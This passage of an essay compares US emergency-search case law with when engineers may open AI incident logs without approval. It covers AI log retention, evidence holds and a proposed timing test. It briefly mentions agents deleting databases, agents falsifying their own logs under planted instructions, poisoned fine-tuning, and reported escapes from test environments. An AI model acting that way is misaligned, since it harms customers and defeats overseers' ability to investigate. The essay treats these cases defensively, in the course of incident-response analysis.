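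The first condition is true of practically every drunk driver, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the second. At the usual rates of decline, Mitchell's blood alcohol would have stayed above the legal limit of 0.08 for another seven to nine and a half hours. The plurality's conditions don't require police to consider how long the evidence will remain useful. If engineers had to meet only the first condition, they could open almost any log without prior approval, because companies schedule so many logs for deletion.

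The plurality left an exception, and the Court sent the case back so that Mitchell could try to use it. He would have to show that nobody would have drawn his blood if police hadn't wanted an alcohol reading. He would also have to show that police could not reasonably have thought applying for a warrant would interfere with other pressing duties. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's notes on later cases, courts there make the defendant prove both points. In *Sauter*, by contrast, the state had to prove the emergency. Sauter was also unconscious, so prosecutors might have had a much easier case if it had come up after *Mitchell*.

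The first part of the exception makes sense because a police test adds little to the intrusion when a hospital is drawing a patient's blood for medical reasons anyway. Similarly, if staff must read the agent's delete commands to restore the customer's orders after the database incident, an investigator who reads the same lines adds little to the loss of privacy. That wouldn't justify reading the rest of the customer's conversation.

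Justice Thomas supplied the fifth vote but rejected the plurality's test. He repeated his view from *McNeely* that falling blood alcohol creates an emergency as soon as police have probable cause, whether or not the driver is conscious. In a passage reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Mitchell v. Wisconsin*, he complained that under the plurality's rule, urgent circumstances are generally present "except when they aren't". He expected the exception to help defendants so rarely that it would mainly make work for officers and courts.

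Sotomayor dissented with Ginsburg and Kagan. As The Federal Docket reports, she noted that Wisconsin had conceded its officers had time to get a warrant. She also rejected the idea that, without the new rule, police would have to choose between helping people and securing evidence. The state had defended the test on a different ground, a law that treats driving as consent to testing. Howe (2019), in *Opinion analysis*, explains that Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately because the Court had agreed to decide the consent question but decided a different one. He would have dismissed the case and waited for one that properly raised the emergency argument.

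Wisconsin's concession is a strong objection to applying the plurality's rule to Mitchell himself, but a weaker one to the rule in general. An officer at a serious crash may have to help injured people and control traffic, with nobody else there to request a warrant. Jackson (2019), a law professor, thought press coverage had made the decision sound broader than it was. Only four justices supported the presumption, which covers drivers who can't take a breath test and allows exceptions.

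### When a general rule is usually right

In *Lange*, decided two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat every flight by someone suspected of a minor crime as an emergency in itself, although that rule would have been right most of the time. Lange's own lawyer accepted that police chasing such a suspect could still enter a home without a warrant "nine times out of 10 or more". Justice Brett Kavanaugh therefore saw almost no practical difference between Justice Kagan's case-by-case approach and the categorical rule Chief Justice Roberts favored.

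Kagan was concerned about the remaining cases, such as that of a teenager who drove without taillights and, when police signalled him to stop, continued two blocks to his parents' house and hid in the bathroom. Officers could have waited for a warrant without losing anything important. She also noted that an officer who reasonably fears a suspect will flush drugs down the toilet can already enter because of that danger, so the categorical rule would matter only when the officer had no such reason to hurry.

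The same argument applies to the engineer. She needs a categorical rule only if she could have reached an approver or saved the records another way, and in that case there is little reason to excuse her for acting without approval.

*Lange* has limits as a precedent for company records. It concerned the home, which the Court protects more strongly than anywhere else, and it left open whether chasing someone suspected of a felony is always an emergency. Kavanaugh thought earlier cases had already settled that it is. So the justices will accept some general rules, but they wanted better evidence of urgency than a suspect's flight from a minor charge.

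Kagan also relied on *Welsh v. Wisconsin* (1984). A driver had abandoned his car and walked home, where police entered without a warrant and arrested him for drunk driving, which in his case carried no jail sentence. The state argued that his blood alcohol might have fallen while officers waited for a judge. The Court rejected the argument because the offence was minor. The plurality in *McNeely* later said, however, that a serious crime doesn't by itself show that police lacked time to get a warrant.

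### Stopping harm and collecting proof

The people arrested in *Brigham City, Utah v. Stuart* (2006) tried to use *Welsh* to show that their offences were too minor to justify the police entry. Officers answering a 3 a.m. complaint about a loud party looked through a screen door and saw four adults struggling to restrain a teenager. He broke free and punched one of them, who spat blood into a sink. An officer opened the door and shouted, but nobody heard him, so he stepped into the kitchen and shouted again until the fight stopped.

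Roberts, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that the only possible emergency in *Welsh* had been the need to preserve evidence, whereas these officers faced ongoing violence and didn't have to wait for another punch before entering. He added that it didn't matter whether they went in to help the injured man or to make arrests, as long as the facts justified the entry.

If an officer's motives don't matter, the law needs another way to stop officers from using a rescue as an excuse to look for evidence, so it limits the entry to what the danger requires. In *Case v. Montana*, the January 2026 decision about the suicidal man, the U.S. Supreme Court discussed an earlier case in which police visited Edward Caniglia, whose wife feared he might kill himself. After Caniglia agreed to go to a hospital and left, officers entered his home and took two handguns. They never argued that anyone inside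 needed emergency help, and the Court refused to recognise a broader power to enter homes as part of looking after the community.

Suppose the engineer had to open a running agent's live session to stop it from deleting a hospital's medication records. She might learn a lot about the cause while doing so, but once the agent was off, she would be in much the same position as the police after Caniglia had left for the hospital. The danger to patients would no longer justify reading more of the logs to find out why it had happened, unless patients still needed protection from the damage already done.

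Gorsuch's separate opinion in *Case* is relevant to the engineer because it discusses private citizens. He traced the emergency rule to an old common-law privilege that lets anyone enter another person's property when this reasonably appears necessary to prevent serious physical harm. Whoever enters may do only what a reasonable person would think the emergency requires. Gorsuch was writing about homes and land, so the privilege doesn't transfer directly to a company's servers. Even as an analogy, it would help the engineer protect patients but wouldn't give her a right to gather proof.

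### What a judge would consider

A judge applying these cases to lost evidence would first compare how soon the evidence would be lost with how long approval would take. In the original database case, if a second manager could answer in twenty minutes, the engineer should wait, however important the log is. If nobody could answer before midnight, she could credibly claim urgency, but she would still have to explain why she couldn't save the records without reading them.

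How much she may open then depends on how intrusive the search is and whether a milder one would do. She might learn what she needs that night from a list of delete commands and leave the customer's messages until she has approval in the morning. The judge would also consider whether she had other urgent duties. An engineer working alone to restore the customer's orders has a better excuse for not seeking approval than one with two colleagues free to make calls.

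The last factor is how serious the incident is. Losing a live order database could stop a business from trading, so few people would call it trivial. If the agent had only misfiled some old invoices, the engineer would struggle to justify looking at private records without permission, even with the midnight deadline approaching.

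## Which AI records disappear, and how fast

Blood alcohol falls at a roughly known rate, so the judges in *McNeely* could estimate how much evidence an hour's delay would lose. An AI incident leaves many kinds of record, which last from less than a second to several years, so whether the engineer has to hurry depends on which records she needs.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank AI records by how quickly they disappear, adapting a list that computer investigators use to decide what to collect first. The working memory of the chips that run the model disappears first, because the next request may overwrite it. It is followed by the context window (the full text the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents), network traffic in transit, and the memory of the host computer. Logs, searchable document stores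 and saved agent traces last longer, weights last longer still, and training data lasts longest. The two researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested this approach on a large set of real investigations. The ranking is a sensible guide to the hardware, but how long a log lasts depends mostly on the retention setting somebody chose.

### Prompts, outputs and reasoning traces

On consumer services, the user largely decides how long prompts and outputs last. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, each company keeps a saved chat until the user deletes it. A deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately and normally from the company's systems within 30 days. OpenAI may also keep a temporary chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days.

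Business customers often reach a model through an API, which connects their software to the developer's servers. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. For the Gemini API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a retention period of 55 days. Google's cloud business has separate terms. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log prompts to most of its own models when automated classifiers detect suspicious activity, and it keeps those prompts for up to 90 days.

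"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so an investigator can't count on finding the log even on day two. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep conversation content by default on its API, except for its most capable models, for which it keeps the content for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and now including the 5.2 versions of both. Anthropic introduced the minimum because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, but it also gives investigators a period they can plan around.

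On a 30-day schedule, the engineer's midnight deadline matters only if she needs records that are already a month old. Those might include the customer's original instructions to the agent, but not the command that deleted the database. The servers would not erase that evening's records until the following month. Waiting twenty minutes for a second manager to approve access would use about 1/2,000 of the 30 days, and waiting until nine the next morning would use less than 2 percent. If the developer keeps its logs for a much shorter time, the midnight deadline could matter for newer records too.

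A bigger danger is that nobody notices the incident until the logs have gone. The retention period starts when the agent acts, whether or not anyone has seen the damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A customer who discovers after five weeks that an agent has been altering invoices may find that a 30-day log no longer holds the earliest changes, and emergency access would not recover them. Fortuna's blog post for incident responders, *When the AI lies to its own logs*, warns that much of this data expires in 7 to 30 days, while lawyers and compliance staff are still working out what happened.

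Some records last longer. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety classifiers flag it as a violation of the usage policy, and it keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. But the classifiers may not flag a conversation in which an agent wrecks a database while carrying out an honest customer's request. Records of such an incident are more likely to survive if someone files a bug report, because Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years.

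Reasoning traces are usually stored in the same logs, but fewer people have copies. A customer's own software can store the prompts it sent and the answers it received, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the developer may have reasoning traces that nobody else can see. If the developer deletes those traces, no copy is left. Parts of a trace can also be lost during a run. For example, Anthropic offers a feature that clears old tool results and reasoning from the conversation as the agent works. Unless the system logs each request separately, the final transcript may lack the passage where the plan went wrong.

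### Zero data retention

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after returning a response. These agreements appeal to banks, hospitals and law firms that have promised to keep information confidential. The provider then has no ordinary conversation log, so an engineer would gain nothing by skipping approval. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse. Vetting customers does less to prevent mistakes by an agent working for an honest customer.

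Some records survive even under a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic may still keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and it also keeps its safety classifiers' results. Customers with these agreements can still use several features that the agreements don't cover because they need storage to work. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and data from code-execution containers, the temporary computers in which a model runs programs, for up to 30 days. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says customers must take specific steps in several areas before they actually have zero retention. An investigator should check which features the agent used before concluding that nothing survives.

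Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement with Private Safety Processing, a zero-retention system that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for patterns across a customer's interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content but the customer controls the encryption keys. In both versions, OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem without seeing the conversation.

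Anthropic later announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models until the system was ready. Both companies' systems can preserve evidence that plain zero retention would discard, but the customer controls it. An engineer at the developer could not open these logs on her own even if the rules allowed it. That should cause little trouble in the database case, since the customer is the victim and wants an explanation. It is a bigger problem when the developer suspects the customer of misuse, because the suspect then controls the evidence.

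OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag, but it cannot recover earlier conversations.

### Tool calls, agent memory and outside records

A model can write that it is archiving a file and then send a command that deletes it. The record of tool calls shows which command it sent. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep records of the actions the agent attempted, the information each tool returned, how the agent got access, and the state of the tool before, during and after. If an agent deleted a database, these records would include the delete command, the account whose permissions the agent used, and the contents of the database beforehand.

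How long these records last depends heavily on the product. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI does the same with the stored state of its agent service. Working files can disappear sooner. OpenAI deletes the data in a hosted container when the container expires or the customer removes it, and some temporary files in ChatGPT Enterprise can expire after 48 hours. But Anthropic's compliance system for businesses keeps transcripts of sessions run on users' own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, for six years by default.

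Many agents also save notes from one session to use in the next. A note that wrongly labelled the live database as a test copy would help explain what the agent did to it, but the agent may overwrite that note the next time it runs. Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing memory systems may not support tracing an action back to a note. Document stores also change as people add and remove files, so a copy that an investigator makes on Friday may not contain what the agent retrieved on Monday.

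Other companies may hold some of the evidence. OpenAI warns customers that when an agent sends data to a third party's tool server, the third party's retention policy applies. Websites may keep their own records of an agent's visits. When customers use Anthropic's Covered Models through Amazon or Google, the retained conversations stay in the cloud company's environment. In the database case, the company that hosts the customer's cloud account may well have its own log of the deletion. The engineer should check whether it does before she claims that the only evidence will be lost at midnight.

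### Running machines and access logs

While a model runs, its chips' memory holds intermediate results, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider recovering these "largely aspirational" with current tools. Investigators usually need special recording equipment or software in place before the incident. The context window is easier to capture, but it usually disappears when the request ends unless the system logged it.

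Providers keep some of this material briefly. OpenAI may hold encrypted cache data, which saves the model from processing the same prompt twice, on its machines for up to 24 hours. When a customer runs a request in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for roughly ten minutes. One Anthropic feature holds a conversation in memory and deletes it within an hour of its last use. These deadlines are short enough that someone could miss them while waiting for a sleeping manager to approve access. Missing them matters less if the prompt is also in a log, because a developer that still has the same weights and settings can process it again and largely recreate the intermediate results.

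In the database case, staff switched the agent off within minutes, so the contents of its working memory were probably lost before the engineer began thinking about approval. Skipping approval would probably not have saved them, just as searching faster could not have saved the opium fumes for the Seattle officers in *Johnson*.

Access logs last much longer. They record who opened an account or a file, which helps an investigator tell an agent's actions from those of an employee or a thief with stolen credentials. Anthropic keeps the activity feed in its compliance system for six years. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that a tamper-proof log records every time its staff open a retained conversation. An investigator may therefore be able to prove who opened a conversation long after the conversation has disappeared.

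### Why weights usually last

A deployed model's weights are stored in one or more files, which the developer needs for as long as it sells the model. Using the model does not normally change the weights. An investigator can check this with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. If even one number in the weights changes, the hash will almost certainly change too. A developer that records the hash on the night of the incident can show months later that the file is the same. Investigators can therefore usually wait for approval to examine the weights without losing evidence, so the risk of losing it rarely justifies emergency access to them.

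A hash cannot show which version of a model produced a particular answer, though. Providers may send requests to different versions or update a model without telling customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an observed behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. For now, that link is often recorded only in the logs, so a developer could keep the weights for years but delete the only evidence that they produced the answer.

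The weights themselves can also be lost. A developer may replace a version and eventually delete it, and outsiders can no longer test the old model once the provider withdraws it. Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, can help show when a fault first appeared, but developers have less reason to keep them than the finished model. If a system keeps learning while people use it, its weights change from day to day, and the version that caused the harm survives only if somebody saved a copy in time.

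### What different investigators can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an investigation depends above all on how much of the system the investigator can access. In their invented example, a financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer has full ("white-box") access, including to the weights and training data. It traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning data and can report this with high confidence.

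The advice firm has partial, or "grey-box", access, so it can read its own prompts, document store and tool records, but not the model's internals. It replays the incident and finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. A regulator with "black-box" access can see only inputs and outputs. It can show that the assistant behaved harmfully, but not whether the fault lay in the model or in what the model was reading. The regulator then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

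The example is hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how often investigations turn out this way. But outsiders do face the difficulty it describes. The records that disappear first are available only if someone was already capturing them, and the durable ones usually belong to the developer. A regulator may therefore have good reason to fear losing evidence but no records it can access quickly.

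### How long companies must keep logs

Companies mostly choose these retention periods themselves, though the EU AI Act will eventually set a minimum for some systems. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure.

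Those rules do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside other products. An agent that tidies up old files would probably not count as high-risk even then.

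The US government has a stricter standard for its own agencies. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* describes a baseline that keeps logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, encourages other organisations to use its guidance as a benchmark, but that does not oblige an AI developer to follow it. The guidance also treats AI outputs as derived data rather than authoritative records of events, so a developer following it could not delete a log and keep only an AI-written summary.

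Evidence of an incident can be deleted before the report is due. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a developer keeps logs for 30 days and discovers an incident 16 days after it happens. The report would be due on day 31, when the logs of the incident could already be gone.

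Besides an extendable default period, Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, even if nobody has reported a problem. Their examples are agents that help with financial decisions, make purchases through a user's accounts or view weapons-related material. An agent with permission to delete a company's live data seems to belong on that list. This approach makes more sense than keeping everything for years, because longer storage exposes more private conversations to theft and misuse.

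### Four ways to lose a record

Few AI records disappear gradually, the way alcohol leaves the blood. The closest match is a system whose document store people keep editing and whose software the provider keeps adjusting. Each change makes the incident a little harder to reproduce, but an investigator who arrives a week later can still learn something. The reasoning in *McNeely* would support getting approval first if the delay did little damage. However, an expert can estimate a driver's earlier alcohol level from a late test, while an engineer can't work out a document store's earlier contents that way because it doesn't change at a standard rate.

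Scheduled deletion is predictable, like the loss of evidence in *McNeely*, but it happens all at once. A log with four weeks left loses nothing overnight, so the argument for waiting for approval is even stronger than it was for McNeely's blood test. If only ten minutes remain and no approver is available, the engineer is closer to the "now or never" situation that the Court distinguished from falling blood alcohol. Even then, somebody can often pause the deletion without reading the log.

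Shutdowns and repairs cause sudden and often deliberate losses. Staff may restart a server to stop an agent, or restore a database over the damaged copy that shows what happened. The nearest legal comparison is *Sauter*, in which surgery was about to make the driver's blood unavailable to police. Stopping the harm has to come first, as the surgery did. But engineers usually have more control over the timing than the police at that hospital had, and can sometimes copy a damaged disk before they repair it. The emergency ends with the restart, so it is a poor reason to open other logs an hour later.

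Deliberate alteration is the closest parallel to the suspect who is about to flush drugs down a toilet. An employee might edit a log to hide a mistake, or a user might delete an incriminating chat, though the provider may still have a copy for up to 30 days. Fortuna warns that if an AI agent can write to its own logs, planted instructions can make it suppress or falsify entries. While such an agent is running, seconds may matter, and nobody should wait for a manager's approval. The urgent step is to cut off the agent's access to the logs, which does not require anyone to read them. If the agent has already changed the entries, opening the log quickly will not restore them, and the engineer will need an independent record, such as the cloud host's, to find out what the agent did.

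## Saving records without examining them

In the database case, the engineer can often save the logs from the midnight deletion without opening them. She can pause the deletion or make a sealed copy, then ask the manager in the morning for permission to read the logs. Either step is a hold, which preserves the logs without anyone reading them. A hold removes the deadline, which was her main argument for emergency access. American courts have considered the same choice between holding evidence and searching it in cases about a trailer and a pair of phones.

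### The man on the porch

On 2 April 1997, Tera McArthur asked two Illinois police officers to accompany her while she collected her belongings from the trailer she shared with her husband, Charles. When she came out, she told the assistant chief, John Love, that Charles had slid some marijuana under the couch. Charles refused to let the police search. Love sent the other officer with Tera to get a warrant and told Charles he couldn't go back in alone. Charles went in two or three times for cigarettes and phone calls, and Love watched from just inside the door. The other officer had the warrant less than two hours after the police arrived. The police then searched the trailer and found a pipe, a box for marijuana and less than 2.5 grams of the drug.

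In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one that police had acted lawfully when they kept Charles McArthur out of his trailer while they got a search warrant. Justice Breyer relied on four circumstances in combination. The officers had probable cause, and they had good reason to think McArthur would get rid of the drugs if they left him alone. They neither searched the trailer nor arrested him until a magistrate had approved the search. And they kept him out for no longer than diligent officers needed to get the warrant.

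Justice David Souter agreed, but noted that if Charles had gone back inside unaccompanied, he would probably have flushed the drugs, and that danger could have justified an immediate search. Souter asked why the police couldn't then let him go in, follow him, and search without a warrant. He answered that the law strongly prefers warrants, which makes it legitimate to secure a place first and search it later. An engineer who could pause the midnight deletion, but lets the timer run and opens the logs at 11:50 because they are about to disappear, would likewise be using a preventable emergency to justify a search without approval.

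*Execution of Search Warrants*, part of a legal treatise, calls the decision narrow and warns that it does not justify every seizure of a home before a warrant is issued. Breyer contrasted it with a case in which the Court found that police had acted unreasonably in holding a traveller's luggage for 90 minutes, partly because they had not been diligent. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the privacy of a home mattered more than such a minor offence, which Illinois put in the same class as feeding livestock on a public highway. Breyer replied that the offences could carry jail time, and that keeping a man out of his home for a while is much less intrusive than entering it. By that reasoning, an incident too minor to justify reading private logs might still justify saving them.

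### Phones and remote wiping

A phone's owner can sometimes erase it remotely, which gave police an argument for searching phones immediately after an arrest. The U.S. Supreme Court considered two such searches in *Riley v. California* (2014). In one, officers searched Brima Wurie's phone without a warrant and used its call log to find his apartment. They secured the apartment but waited for a warrant before searching it, and then found 215 grams of crack cocaine and a gun inside.

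The justices held unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. ABA Journal's *SCOTUS rules against warrantless cellphone searches in 'sweeping endorsement of digital privacy'* reports Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning that officers could prevent remote wiping by turning the phone off, removing its battery or putting it in a Faraday bag, which blocks radio waves. If a wipe was imminent, they might still be able to search at once. Roberts also suggested that officers might disable a phone's automatic lock, a step he thought courts could judge by the principles in *McArthur*.

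Roberts also rejected the government's argument because he saw little reason to think remote wiping was common (Faegre Drinker, 2014). That reason doesn't help much with AI logs, because companies routinely delete them. The rest of *Riley* applies well, since changing a deletion setting is at least as easy as putting a phone in a bag. As *Riley* also illustrates, turning off an unlocked phone prevents a remote wipe but may leave police unable to unlock it again, whereas a Faraday bag may keep it unlocked. Responders face the same problem with a running server, because cutting its power erases its memory and disconnecting it from the network usually does not.

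### Requests and orders to preserve

Police can ask a provider to preserve records instead of placing a hold themselves. Section 2703(f) of the federal criminal code, as published by GovInfo, requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve records they already have when a government body asks, "pending the issuance of a court order or other process". They must keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government renews the request. The section is part of the same stored-communications statute that investigators already appear to be using for chatbot records. If police asked on day 2 of a 30-day retention period, the provider would have to keep the log until day 92, or day 182 with a renewal.

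USENIX's *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*, a slide from 2001, says that the government needs no court order to request preservation but must still meet the usual standards before it can receive the data. A request covers only existing records, so it would not save anything a still-running agent wrote afterward.

A related provision, the U.S. Code's *Backup preservation* section, lets the government require, in certain subpoenas and court orders, that the provider make a backup copy without telling the customer. The provider has two business days, so an order that arrives on a Friday afternoon might not produce a copy until Tuesday, too late for a midnight deletion. The engineer on call can act much faster than any of these procedures allows.

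Courts can also order a company to keep records as they are created. The best-known example involving AI came from a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles. The news organisations in the case wanted to know whether ChatGPT's answers reproduced their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises, but the district judge upheld the order. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention agreements.

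OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, along with later logs from accounts that the news organisations identified. The order did not entitle the newspapers to read everything OpenAI was keeping. They had to litigate separately for a sample of 20 million conversations from before the hold began, with identifying details removed.

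European law protects the AI system itself as well as its records. Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident without delay. But the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An unofficial compliance guide by Standard Intelligence interprets this broadly, advising companies to preserve evidence before any rollback or configuration change unless the system is actively causing harm. The article itself restricts investigations, not every repair, but the guide's advice is sensible because a rollback meant as a repair can still destroy the faulty configuration.

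The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission. The article also doesn't stop anyone from reading logs. It probably binds few companies now, if any, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### How to place a hold

The engineer's first step is to suspend deletion. Many companies run a scheduled program that deletes log files over a certain age. Switching the program off is quick, but it keeps every customer's logs. A narrower method is to mark only the files from the incident. Amazon's cloud storage, for example, has a legal-hold setting that stops anyone from deleting or overwriting a marked file until someone removes the mark. A company can let its on-call staff set the mark without letting them read the file.

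For anything that people or software keep changing, such as a document store or an agent's saved notes, she also needs a snapshot, which is a copy of the data at one moment. If a machine is still running, she should copy its memory before its disks, as advised in the *Evidence Collection Guide* (2026), a sample procedure for responders. Standard Intelligence adds the model's version and configuration to the list of things to capture. These details help show which model produced an answer.

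Next, a program calculates a hash of the copy, and the engineer records it somewhere she can't later edit. If the hash still matches six months later, nobody has changed the file, but the log may have been inaccurate or incomplete when she copied it. For example, if the agent falsified an entry at nine and she hashed the log at ten, the copy contains the false entry and its hash still matches. Open Exam Prep's *Incident Investigation and Evaluation*, a study guide for security managers, adds that investigators should work on a copy, never the original.

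She then seals the copy by encrypting it and giving the key to somebody else, such as the company's privacy lawyer. Otherwise, the person who made the copy could open it at any time. Finally, she starts a chain of custody, a record of who has handled the copy, when and why. A gap in that record may lead a court to exclude the evidence.

A computer has to read every byte of a file to copy or hash it, but no person learns what the customer wrote. The closest comparison is the sealed parcel in *Jacobsen*, which agents could hold without searching it.

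Model weights usually don't need to be copied. The developer can record their hash and block their deletion instead. A copy would be another file that a thief could steal, and a deployed model's weights will usually still be there the next day. A model that keeps learning from its users is an exception, and someone should copy its weights that night.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

Three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, include evidence among ten voluntary practices for AI incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the government's preferred term for AI. NIST sets technical standards, and the NSA is an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision, but the agencies say it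 may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance followed a summer in which several developers' models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The database deletion would probably qualify, unless the customer's request was ambiguous enough to cover it. If a planted instruction caused the deletion, the agencies would not treat it primarily as a control incident, because they count a malicious instruction as an instruction. An investigator may be unable to tell what caused the deletion without the logs, so a company should save them before it decides how to classify the event.

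The response stage begins with practice 5, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", followed by practice 6, "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity". Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, summarises the stage as evidence first and "then" shutdown. The agencies probably didn't intend this as a strict order, because under practice 1 developers should build ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent when they detect an incident. If responders followed the order strictly, they would be copying logs while an agent carried on deleting files.

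Another recommendation in practice 1 can make evidence harder to keep. The agencies advise developers to run agents, where possible, on single-use machines, which are discarded after one task. Discarding the machine prevents an agent from leaving hidden notes or programs for later sessions, but it also destroys anything stored only there. A developer that follows this advice should therefore have the system automatically copy the machine after an incident, before discarding it.

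NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages every organisation that uses these systems to adopt the practices, but the guidance itself sets no penalty for companies that ignore them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection among the areas for future work that emerged from a May meeting of more than 400 people.

Preparation matters because a hold saves only what somebody has already recorded. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, told that workshop that customers lack prompt logs, model version histories and traces of agents' decisions. In its slides, AWS warned, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends keeping at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls and queries to document stores. A company that records none of these will have almost nothing to investigate, even if it places a hold within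 seconds.

### Comparing three times

No court or agency has adopted a test for choosing between holding AI records and reading them without approval. *McNeely*, *McArthur* and *Riley* together suggest one, which is a proposal and not existing law. It compares three lengths of time, measured from when the responder learns of the problem:

- *T*, the time left before the record is lost
- *A*, the time needed to get approval to read it
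- *H*, the time needed to place a hold

The risk of losing evidence supports examining a record without approval only if the record would be lost before approval could arrive (*T* < *A*) and before a hold could be in place (*T* < *H*). If approval can arrive in time, the responder should wait for it. If a hold can be in place in time, she should use it and then wait for approval. When both conditions are met, she must still show that the incident is serious enough and that she is reading no more than she needs. The test doesn't cover reading an agent's live output to stop it from hurting people.

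Suppose a log will be deleted in 20 hours and approval takes two. Waiting for approval leaves 18 hours to spare, so the risk of losing the log doesn't justify access without approval, even if nobody can pause the deletion. The engineer should still try to place a hold on the log, in case the approver is ill or the two-hour estimate is wrong.

Now suppose an investigator's colleagues must shut a machine down in ten minutes (*T*), and its memory will be lost when they do. Approval would take two hours (*A*), but copying the memory takes only five minutes (*H*). She should therefore copy it, let her colleagues shut the machine down, and then ask for approval to open the copy. She has only five minutes to spare, so if she spends the first six searching the memory for clues, the copy won't finish and she will lose evidence she could have saved.

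If copying took fifteen minutes, both conditions would be met, but copying part of the memory might still be better than reading it. At a steady speed, she could copy two-thirds of it in the ten minutes she has, starting with the part the agent was using.

Copying digital records is much faster than reading them. A gigabyte of plain English text contains roughly 170 million words. A disk that copies 100 megabytes a second needs ten seconds to copy it, while someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than a year. Reading also preserves nothing unless the reader writes it down. So cases that pass the test will mostly involve information that appears briefly on a screen and can't be exported, and even then a screenshot will usually capture more than a hurried look.

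A company can also create a passing case accidentally through its permissions. If only a storage administrator can pause the deletion, and he is asleep too, *H* becomes the time it takes to wake him. In the database case, that could leave the engineer with three hours, no approver and no power to place a hold. But if she can open the log, she can probably also export it. Her best emergency step would be to export the file without opening it, encrypt it, and tell the approver what she did. The company could avoid the problem by letting on-call staff place holds without being able to read the records.

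Justice Thomas objected that *McNeely* required officers to guess how long a warrant would take. The three-times test also requires guesses, but a wrong guess does less harm when the engineer only places a hold. If she thinks a log has one hour left and it actually has ten, she can release the unnecessary hold, whereas if she had opened the log, she would already have read the customer's messages.

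### Reading some records to find others

Responders may object that they can't save the right records until they have read some of them. In the database case, they know the agent, the customer and the time, which is enough to save everything from that session. Choosing records is harder when an agent has been altering invoices for weeks, because nobody knows which sessions matter. The company could save all the customer's logs and then run an automated search for sessions that changed an invoice. That search would be narrow, like the breath test in *Birchfield*.

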